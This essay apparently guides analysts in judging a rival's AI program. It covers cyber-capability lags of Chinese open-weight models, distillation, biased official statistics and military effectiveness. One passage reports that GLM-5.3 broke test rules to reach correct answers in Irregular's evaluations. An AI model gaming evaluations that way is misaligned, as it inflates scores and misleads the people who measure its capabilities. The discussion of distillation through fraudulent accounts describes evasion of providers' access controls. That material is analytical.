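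The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. In the second, a model had to work alone through a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

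GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The simulated network also had no defenders, and UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

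CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same cyber lag, placing the model level with Opus 4.6. Its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. DeepSeek's lag had been eight months, but part of the improvement may come from a change in benchmarks, since CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a test called ExploitBench. On PortBench, which both assessments used, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

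In July the two institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 reached the most serious level in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best American models.

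K3's overall cyber rating has a wide interval because the testers could run only one benchmark of the kind the rating uses. Small differences on that benchmark should be treated with caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in the joint test but 21 percent when CAISI tested it alone earlier the same month.

#### GLM-5.3 and the six-month lead

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published its weights a few weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench. Even in Z.ai's own results, the ranking of the models depended on the benchmark.

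Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, a competitor, and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. On that test, a Chinese company had taken about four months to match a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely.

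The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party relied on this result in a joint report in November 2026. They wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", particularly cybersecurity. They also cited CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That finding compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so it does not show how far the model is from the American frontier.

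Broader tests show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined cyber index and puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier was 6 to 7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

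| Chinese model | Tester | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, building attacks | Mythos Preview | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined index | The closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

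The committees' claim is right about one important skill but too strong for cybersecurity as a whole. Their evidence for parity comes from a test by a single American company that competes with Z.ai and argues that open release of such models is dangerous. Epoch's index is broader and, if anything, supports the six-month rule. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Lyptus Research estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind.

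Z.ai still caught up on that one skill strikingly fast. Adding the usual lag of 4 to 7 months to the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend, an analyst in April could reasonably have expected a Chinese match in about a year. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training on practice tasks. Such training usually takes much less compute than building a new base model. A country with few chips may therefore close the gap in a chosen skill long before it closes the gap overall, and an average lag will hide that.

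Test scores can also mislead when a model breaks the rules of a test to reach the right answer, because the score then overstates its skill at the intended task. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes instruction violations that Irregular found in separate evaluations. The right correction is less clear when judging danger, since a real attacker does not care whether the model follows rules.

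A model close to the frontier also does not necessarily cause harm. According to Blanco, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. But attackers may not need the newest model. The House Homeland Security Committee cites breaches at several large South Korean banks that autumn in which, by public accounts, the attacker used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

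The lag matters to defenders because it is the time they have to prepare. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became freely available. The software's owners can repair more of those flaws in time if the lag is seven months rather than four.

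### Distillation

American officials and companies attribute much of China's progress to distillation of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The White House made a similar charge in April. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise the source of requests.

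The Chinese government rejected the White House's accusation. DeepSeek had already denied copying OpenAI's models when its R1 paper went through peer review in 2025. It said that its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models, and that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. That denial covers R1 and is little evidence about later models. The companies making the complaint hold most of the evidence of fraudulent accounts, so outsiders cannot check it. Large-scale collection probably took place, since several companies and the US government describe the same methods. It is much less certain how much this improved the Chinese models, and there is no good public estimate.

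Tests of finished models do not show whether a developer copied another model. In a memorandum of April 23, the White House argued that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on selected benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 fits that description, with high scores on public tests and low ones on held-out tests. But a developer that trained hard for public benchmarks without copying anyone would show the same pattern, and GPT-5.4 mini shows it too.

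Distilled models are not always inferior either. A day after the memorandum, Lebovic (2026) wrote in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's description had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. He gave the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. A developer can train a model on copied answers, then improve it through practice on tasks that a computer can mark. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks this way, according to Axios.

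Whether it matters that a rival copied a capability depends on the question being asked. An official worried about attacks on hospitals should ignore where the ability came from, because a copied model works as well as an original one with the same score. The first Soviet atomic bomb, for example, followed an American design and worked. The origin does matter to an analyst forecasting the rival's position in three years. A program that relies on copying can follow the leader closely but cannot easily pass it, and it will fall further behind if the leader stops releasing its best models or gets better at blocking fraudulent accounts.

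That gives a way to estimate how much distillation matters. Copying can begin only after the original is available, so a rival can't gain a lead on a held-out test by copying. If Chinese models kept the same lag after American companies cut off most of the fraudulent accounts, distillation was probably a small part of their progress, and if the lag grew by several months, it was probably a large part. New chip controls or a weak release could also lengthen the lag, so the comparison would need care.

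### Can an American agency referee the contest?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American technology. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes CAISI as a key part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. A Chinese reader could fairly object that the evaluator works for one of the competitors.

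CAISI's interest in the outcome affects its presentation more than its numbers. That first study stressed that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Seven months later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to flatter American companies would have left this out. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models, though it had criticized DeepSeek harshly on that point in 2025.

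Other testers get similar results. CAISI's estimates of the overall lag are eight and six months, and Epoch AI's range from four to seven. UK AISI and CAISI both matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model on short cyber tasks. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the testers were more independent. Britain is an American ally whose institute runs joint tests with CAISI, and Epoch is an American organization. The only Chinese estimate of the lag is DeepSeek's own, of two months, and no neutral laboratory has published an estimate.

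Political pressure can push American tests of a rival's models in either direction. Lutnick wanted DeepSeek to look weak to show that foreign AI was a bad buy, and a year later the House committees wanted GLM-5.3 to look strong to show that it was a threat. The US Air Force had a similar interest in making Soviet missiles look strong. An analyst who knows only that a tester is American therefore cannot tell which way to correct the result.

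Outsiders still cannot fully check CAISI's comparison. They cannot rerun PortBench, which strongly influenced the eight-month figure, because CAISI keeps it private to prevent contamination. Anyone can download the Chinese models, but CAISI tested the cyber skills of American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which their developers do not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory testing the public versions would find that they refuse many of the tasks, and would measure a smaller gap. CAISI could publish PortBench's questions once it has a replacement. Giving a neutral tester the special versions would require the American companies' consent, and they have little reason to give it.

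## Correct for false and self-serving reports

Outsiders can test a model that a rival has released. For most other information, they start with reports from the rival's side, such as a governor's output figures, a company's plans for a factory, or a general's count of ready missiles. Some of these reports are false, and others are true but easy to misread. An analyst can often guess the direction of a report's error from who wrote it and what that person stood to gain, but estimating the size of the error takes more work.

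### Why officials falsify figures

Many officials supply the figures on which their superiors judge them, which gives them a reason to falsify the figures. Chinese provinces, for example, have long reported their own growth to Beijing, which considers growth when it decides promotions. Officials may also falsify figures out of fear. When the Soviet census of 1937 found fewer people than Stalin wanted, the government executed the officials in charge of it.

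Small exaggerations grow as they pass up a hierarchy. Suppose a township adds 10 percent to its harvest, and the county, the prefecture, the province and the ministry each add another 10 percent to the figure they receive:

1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.61

The leadership gets a total that is 61 percent too high, though no one exaggerated by much. If the leaders learn of the exaggeration and divide every figure by 1.61, an honest province that reports 100 gets credit for only 62. Once officials expect the discount, honest reporting hurts them more than before.

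The worst known case of false reporting was in China in 1958, the first year of Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Local officials competed to report record harvests, which newspapers called "satellites" after Sputnik. One county in Guangxi reported 65 tonnes of rice from a single mu, a fifteenth of a hectare, when a good crop was a few hundred kilograms. The leadership announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about 200 million. If reports passed through five levels, an average exaggeration of 13 percent at each would produce an error of that size. The state, misled by these reports, set its grain purchases by the false totals. In 1959 it took about 67 million tonnes from a harvest that had fallen to 170 million, and estimates of the deaths in the famine run from 15 million to 45 million.

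### Night lights as a check on growth

Few outsiders can calculate a country's gross domestic product (GDP) themselves. But satellites record how bright a country is at night, and that light increases with economic activity and is hard for governments to fake. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martinez (2022) used it to look for exaggerated GDP figures in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013.

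Light is an imperfect measure of output, since a country can grow richer in ways that add little of it. So Martinez estimated how much reported GDP rises when light rises by 1 percent, and asked whether the answer depends on how democratic a country is. In simplified form, he fitted

ln(GDP) = b × ln(light) + c × autocracy + d × autocracy × ln(light)

with an adjustment for each country's lasting peculiarities and for each year. If autocrats and democrats report equally honestly, d should be about zero. It came out positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study gives the example of a true rate of 2 percent that a government reports as 2.7. After twenty years of that, the economy would look 15 percent larger than it was.

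Something other than lying, such as a different mix of industries, could produce the pattern. In his 2018 draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez tested several such explanations and rejected them. He also found that the gap grew when governments had more reason to exaggerate, as in years of low growth and the year before an election. In poor countries it appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid and no longer gained by looking poor. It showed up in investment and government spending, which only the government records, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners record too.

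The size of the effect is less certain. The 2018 draft, which covered fewer years, put the inflation of growth at 15 to 30 percent, and only for the most autocratic regimes. *Lost in Translation?*, a review of research using night lights, criticizes economists for relying on an older series of coarse, imprecise satellite images, though this matters more in studies of small areas than in comparisons of whole countries.

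China is a disputed case. Martinez's draft cuts its total growth from 1992 to 2008 by more than a quarter. But *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018), which also used night lights, estimated growth above the official rate. It used the lights to decide how much weight to give each Chinese economic indicator, then combined the indicators into its estimate. An analyst who reads that China grew by 5 percent should therefore allow for anything from about 3.7 percent, which applies Martinez's average, to somewhat more than 5.

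Data center spending is among the least trustworthy figures in a national AI program because it is public investment that only the spender records. Chip imports are among the most trustworthy because the exporting country keeps its own records, as the Malaysian server figures showed.

*Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024) measures the gap between official GDP and GDP predicted from night lights, and finds more manipulation in decentralized countries and less in democracies and open economies. The finding on decentralization is directly relevant to AI because Chinese local governments do much of the spending on AI data centers and chip factories.

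### The Wuhan chip factory

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) was founded in November 2017 and announced an investment of 128 billion yuan, about $20 billion. It promised to make chips with features labeled 14 nanometers and then 7, close to the best in the world at the time. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC, as chief executive. In December 2019 it held a ceremony to welcome a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. A month later it pledged the machine to a bank for a loan of 580 million yuan.

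The private firm that owned 90 percent of the Wuhan chipmaker HSMC had paid in none of the 1.8 billion yuan it owed, but the city's list of major projects recorded about 15 billion yuan as already invested by the end of 2019. The district government admitted in July 2020 that the project was short of money and took it over that November. Early in 2021 it dismissed the remaining staff of HSMC, which had never sold a chip.

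HSMC's founders wanted subsidies, the district wanted a famous project, and the city counted investment, so nobody involved gained by checking. Satellite images would not have exposed the fraud, because the large building they would have shown was real. Better evidence would have come from the things a fraudster is least likely to pay for. A 7-nanometer factory needs hundreds of specialized machines, and HSMC's suppliers knew it had hardly any. China's company register also showed the owner's unpaid capital.

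Judging the whole industry by HSMC would also have been a mistake. In 2023 Huawei surprised many people in Washington by selling a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by another Chinese manufacturer, SMIC.

### Missiles filled with water

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found serious faults in the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Corruption had reportedly left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and some silos in western China with lids that did not work properly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chinese Military Purge Said to Show Corruption, Weakness* (2024), Bloomberg's source said American officials now thought Xi Jinping less likely to consider major military action in the coming years.

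Bloomberg's report of water-filled Chinese missiles relies on one anonymous account. TWZ's *Water-Filled Missiles, Silo Problems Behind China Purge* notes that Bloomberg could not verify the intelligence and did not know which missiles or how many silos it concerned. China does not normally keep its DF-5, a large liquid-fueled missile, filled with fuel, and the missiles meant for the new silo fields burn solid fuel, which nobody can replace with water. The story may have concerned storage tanks, the small thrusters that steer warheads, or cruise missiles, of which the Rocket Force has more than 300, mostly liquid-fueled. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told TWZ that soldiers in many countries sell fuel and replace it with water. So the report is believable, but it could describe anything from a crippled missile force to ordinary theft.

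Such evidence also goes out of date, because governments try to repair the faults they discover. *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025) quotes the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military. In the 2024 edition, the Pentagon judged that the Rocket Force had probably repaired the silos. In the 2025 edition, it judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them, and described how the PLA launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training center in December 2024. Those launches are stronger evidence than the leak, since other countries can see a missile fly or fail. They are still weak evidence about ordinary crews, because a training center may use its best ones.

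*What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles* (2024), a public letter from the Federation of American Scientists, asked why the Pentagon had mentioned none of these faults when it reported on China's nuclear growth three months earlier. The letter also said that the Pentagon's public reports had exaggerated Soviet forces. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, lists similar errors about China. In 1984 the Pentagon's intelligence agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s.

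A source's past errors help predict its future ones only while its interests and methods stay the same. An analyst who learned from this record to discount Pentagon forecasts would later have badly underestimated the growth of the Chinese stockpile. In 2020 the Pentagon expected it to double within ten years, and by 2024, as Erickson reports, it had roughly tripled.

### Strength that nobody reports

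Rivals hide strength as well as weakness, and sometimes readers do the hiding for them. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model, which had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. The company priced those hours at an assumed rent of $2 each:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report said plainly that its cost figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many readers took the figure as the cost of building a leading model. On January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek's next model had become popular, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

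DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure is consistent with the other details it reported. Its 2,048 chips would need about 57 days to work the hours it reported, and it gave the training time as roughly two months. But the figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of owning the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is the rent for a single job and the second is the price of equipment that does many jobs over several years. A fairer comparison is with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the middle of 2024, which the company's head, Dario Amodei, wrote had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Readers who compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget made DeepSeek look far more efficient and far poorer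 than it was.

Companies that own smuggled chips have no reason to report them. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not talk about them because of export controls. He gave no evidence, and his company sold its services to DeepSeek's American rivals and the Pentagon. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mixture of types, many of which Nvidia had sold to China legally. Wang may therefore have been nearly right about the number of chips but wrong to imply that they were smuggled.

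Chinese engineers are often more modest than Chinese officials. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups saw a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute, and that Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening, because American companies kept many of their models private. Yao Shunyu of Tencent disagreed, and thought the leading company could well be Chinese within that period.

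Admissions of weakness usually deserve more trust than boasts. Tang was speaking within days of his company's stock market debut, when most founders would talk up their prospects. But engineers who want more chips, more money and fewer deadlines also have a reason to stress how far behind they are. Lin's ratio is larger than the estimate of about five to one for the two countries' research compute. Both can be right, because Lin compared single companies and one Chinese company has only part of China's chips. These statements are most useful for details an engineer sees directly, such as what uses up the compute, whereas Tang could only guess what the Americans are hiding.

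### Who gains from the report

Sorting sources by what they want gives a first guess at the direction of the error.

| Source | What it may want | Likely error | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company raising money | Investors and subsidies | Too strong | Capital paid in, audited accounts |
| Company with restricted chips | To avoid investigation | Too weak | Power use, both sides' customs records |
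| Local official | Promotion and central funds | Too strong | Output that buyers confirm |
| General | Approval at home, a bigger budget | Own units too ready, the enemy too strong | Exercises and test launches |
| Exporter | Permission to sell | Rival able to manage without the exporter | Prices that smugglers' customers pay |
| Rival laboratory | Tighter controls on competitors | Rival too close, or too dependent on copying | Tests by other outsiders |
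| The analyst's own government | Support for a policy already chosen | Depends on the policy | Its earlier forecasts |

In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Nvidia was then pressing Washington for permission to sell China better chips, partly by arguing that the controls had failed. Huang's remark may be true, but it is weak evidence because he would probably have made it either way.

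The same company may also overstate its resources to investors and understate them to the officials who enforce export controls, so the analyst needs to know the audience as well as the speaker. A source with no motive to deceive can still be badly wrong, as the CIA was when it estimated the cost of Soviet forces.

Agreement among several sources is weak evidence if they copied one another. Kristensen and colleagues warn that government and private reports on Chinese nuclear forces build on each other's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing. Before treating sources as independent, the analyst should trace each one's claim back to whoever first observed or measured it.

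### Military AI trained on false reports

Armed forces increasingly use AI to plan operations, and these systems learn from their own side's records. Suppose unit reports show that 90 percent of missiles are ready to fire, when the true figure is 60 percent. If a commander asks for 60 working missiles, a planning model trained on those reports assigns 67, since 90 percent of 67 is about 60, but only about 40 work.

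More data of the same kind does not fix this, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of reports but a bias that every unit shares stays in the average. Using a model also removes some of the old safeguards. An experienced staff officer may know which brigade always exaggerates, but a single readiness figure does not show who supplied the reports behind it. If commanders learn which reports get favorable results from the model, they have a new reason to send them.

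The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* applies this argument to China. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979 and hopes that simulations will make up for this. Officers who fear contradicting Xi may feed those simulations overly favorable reports, which could lead China to enter a war over Taiwan with too much confidence. The article is a commentary and offers no data on what the PLA's systems are trained on. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of another article makes the same case about political pressure, and notes that Chinese military publications call for human commanders to make the final decisions. This is weak protection if the commanders read the same false reports.

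The US Army has the problem too. In 2015 Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College described how officers routinely certified training that had not taken place. One reason was lack of time, as an earlier count had found 297 days of required training but only 256 available days. A model trained on those certificates would overstate how much training units had completed.

A military can protect itself against false reports by training its models on data from outside the reporting chain, such as fuel gauges, test launches and exercises in which the opposing team wants to win. An analyst judging either side's military AI should ask where its training data come from. Analysts should also check their own tools, since an American model that uses Chinese statistics to forecast Chinese behavior will absorb whatever is false in them.

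### Finding a measure the reporter does not control

A proxy is something measurable that moves with the thing in question. According to economists at the New York Fed, Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he preferred electricity use, rail freight and bank loans to official GDP for judging his province.

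VoxEU's *Measuring and mis-measuring Chinese growth* relies on the principle that a good check has errors unrelated to those in the reported figures. Li's indicators had faults too, since freight and electricity follow heavy industry closely and China was moving into services. In 2015, when China's stock market crashed and official growth slowed only from 7.2 to 6.8 percent, many commentators cited his remark as a reason to suspect a collapse, but Clark and colleagues found no sign of one in the night lights.

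For AI, four kinds of proxy are in common use:

- **Power.** A data center needs about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, counting the rest of the server and the cooling. A site with a 50-megawatt supply can run about 33,000 of them, so an owner who says it runs 100,000 there is wrong. Power gives a ceiling, and a site can fall far short of it.
- **Satellite images.** These show buildings and cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside or whether they are busy.
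- **Procurement notices.** Public tenders show what an army or university wanted and what it offered to pay. They rarely show whether the equipment worked.
- **Tests by outsiders.** These give the most direct check on a released model.

A proxy becomes less useful once the people being checked know about it. In March 2020 the Chinese magazine Caixin reported that local governments in Zhejiang were using electricity consumption to check whether factories had reopened after the first wave of Covid-19. Some businesses responded by leaving lights on and running idle machines.

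Where a proxy has checked earlier reports from the same source, the analyst can estimate the usual bias:

corrected figure = reported figure ÷ usual ratio of reported to verified

Suppose outsiders have checked five data centers that a province announced, and the announced number of chips was 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.6 times the number they found. The typical ratio is the fifth root of the product of these ratios, about 1.29. If the province now announces 100,000 chips, the best estimate is about 78,000, and the highest and lowest ratios give a range of 63,000 to 91,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases, and the cases that get checked may be unusual. Journalists investigate projects they suspect of fraud, so a ratio based on exposed scandals will be too high for ordinary projects.

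An analyst can do the same calculation with model tests. DeepSeek's figure for how far its V4 model lagged was a quarter of CAISI's. One such case should make the analyst doubt DeepSeek's next figure, but it is too little evidence to justify multiplying that figure by four.

Where no proxy exists, the analyst has to widen the range in both directions. For a second province that nobody has checked, the analyst might take 100,000 announced chips to mean anything from 40,000 to 110,000. The top figure exceeds the announcement because some owners hide chips. If the range is too wide to guide a decision, the analyst knows to measure that province's chip count next.

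### Companies in democracies

Democratic governments falsify figures too. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greece's government debt in 2009 and Argentina's inflation in 2014. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues compared official growth in democracies with night lights and found that overstating growth by about 1 percent preceded a rise of about 0.5 percent in the number of voters who supported the government. Democracies therefore face the same temptation as autocracies, though opposition parties, courts and newspapers make false figures harder to sustain.

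The most important claims about an AI program come from companies, and the legal setting of a statement is a better guide to its reliability than the speaker's nationality. American companies face lawsuits and fines for false statements in their audited accounts, so estimates of legal chip sales based on those accounts have narrow ranges. Speeches, launch videos and announced investments get much less scrutiny. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners promised to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. An analyst should treat that promise as a plan, with the same caution as a plan from Wuhan.

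Outright deception also happens. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for advertising AI capabilities they did not have. Builder.ai, a London company with Microsoft among its investors, told lenders to expect about $220 million in sales for 2024, later cut the figure to about $55 million, and collapsed in 2025. The first figure was four times the second, a higher ratio than any in the invented example above, even though Britain has a free press and independent courts.

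The proxy method therefore applies to both sides, with a smaller discount where a false claim is more likely to be caught and punished. Z.ai's accounts, which it must publish as a company listed in Hong Kong, deserve more trust than an American executive's remarks on a podcast. Investors and short sellers also search for exaggeration by American companies, and the analyst can use what they find. But these investors have much less reason to look for models that a company has built and never mentioned.

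## Judge whether its organizations can use what they have

An analyst who has tested a rival's models and corrected its reports may know fairly well what the rival owns without knowing how well the rival would use it. Armies with much the same equipment have often fought very differently, and military researchers have tested explanations for this against real battles. Nobody has done comparable work on AI laboratories, so the analyst has to borrow from the military research and check which parts apply to laboratories.

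### Why equally equipped armies fight differently

Before the 1991 Gulf War against Iraq, professors, officials and generals used computer models, comparisons with past wars and professional judgment to estimate for Congress how many casualties American forces would suffer. The closest estimate was more than twice the actual number, the next closest was six times too high, and most were off by more than a factor of ten. In *Military Power*, the defense analyst Stephen Biddle (2006) argued that anyone who looks only at equipment will badly overrate an army that has good weapons but uses them poorly, as Iraq's did.

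His explanation is force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. By 1914 firepower was so deadly that large formations could no longer cross open ground. The armies that coped best by 1918 used cover, spread out, pinned the enemy down with fire and let small units move on their own initiative. They also kept reserves behind a deep front. He calls this the modern system. An army that masters it suffers much less from an opponent's better weapons, and its numbers start to matter because its soldiers live long enough to fight.

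He began with battles whose outcomes the usual measures would have predicted wrongly. On the Somme in March 1918 they favored the defenders, yet the Germans broke through. In Normandy in July 1944 they favored the attackers, yet a deep German defense stopped the British. He then found that his theory fitted three databases of past battles and wars better than rival theories did. Finally, he took 73 Easting, a 1991 tank battle that researchers had reconstructed minute by minute, and reran it in a Pentagon simulation with seven variations in technology and tactics. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, the Americans lost far more vehicles, even with their superior equipment.

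The evidence has gaps. No database recorded force employment, so Biddle used stand-ins for it. His theory also covers only campaigns to take and hold land, so it leaves out a naval blockade of Taiwan. In *Transformation* (2006), a largely admiring review, Mackubin Owens pointed out that the more skillful army can still lose the war, as Germany did twice. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), a statistical study of wars between states, found that relative military capability predicted victory better than wealth or democracy did. These findings are compatible if skill decides battles and resources matter more as a war goes on. The same may be true of AI, where a well-run laboratory with few chips can win one round of releases but will find it harder to keep winning.

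Analysts can't replace counts with impressions of skill either. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts Biddle's judgment that forecasts based on tactics, morale and leadership also had a poor record.

Some rulers deliberately weaken their own armies to prevent coups. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how a ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers, limits joint training, keeps decisions at the top and discourages commanders from talking to one another. This makes a coup harder to organize, but it also makes the army less effective in battle. She compared North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, and found that these four practices varied within each state as well as between states.

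Iraq is the most useful case for an analyst. Saddam Hussein's army fought poorly at first against Iran but improved greatly in the later years of the war. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) uses declassified documents to trace the change to Saddam's view of the threats he faced, which led him to alter all four practices. After the war he went back to the old ones, and the army performed badly in 1991 and 2003. A judgment of Iraqi competence made in 1982 would have been wrong by 1988, and one made in 1988 would have been wrong by 1991.

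She presented the Iraqi study as a way to develop a theory, so it cannot also test that theory. Wider tests are difficult because, according to *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, researchers lack good measures of relations between rulers and officers across many countries and often count recent coups instead. Coup counts are a poor substitute, since a ruler who successfully guards against coups will have none to count. Using such measures, Biddle and Long found in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* that better-educated people, smoother relations between civilians and soldiers, and a Western cultural background explained most of the apparent military advantage of democracies.

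### The repair shops of 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Arab armies had about 4,500 tanks and Israel had 2,100, yet Israel recovered from heavy early losses and was winning when a cease-fire began on October 25. Eight days later Andrew Marshall met other officials to plan a study of the war. Questions attached to the Joint Staff's memorandum of that meeting covered how closely the Arab armies had followed Soviet doctrine, how good a substitute they were for the Soviet armies in Europe, and whether either side had learned during the fighting. Marshall's office also paid for the Dupuy Institute's *The Middle East War of October 1973 in Historical Perspective* (1976), which examined how performance related to training, organization and doctrine.

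The finding that impressed Marshall most concerned repairs. According to the Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* (2011), Israeli tanks returned to battle three times on average, while Egyptian crews used a tank until something damaged it. If a share r of disabled tanks goes back into action each time, a fleet of N tanks supplies

N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N ÷ (1 − r)

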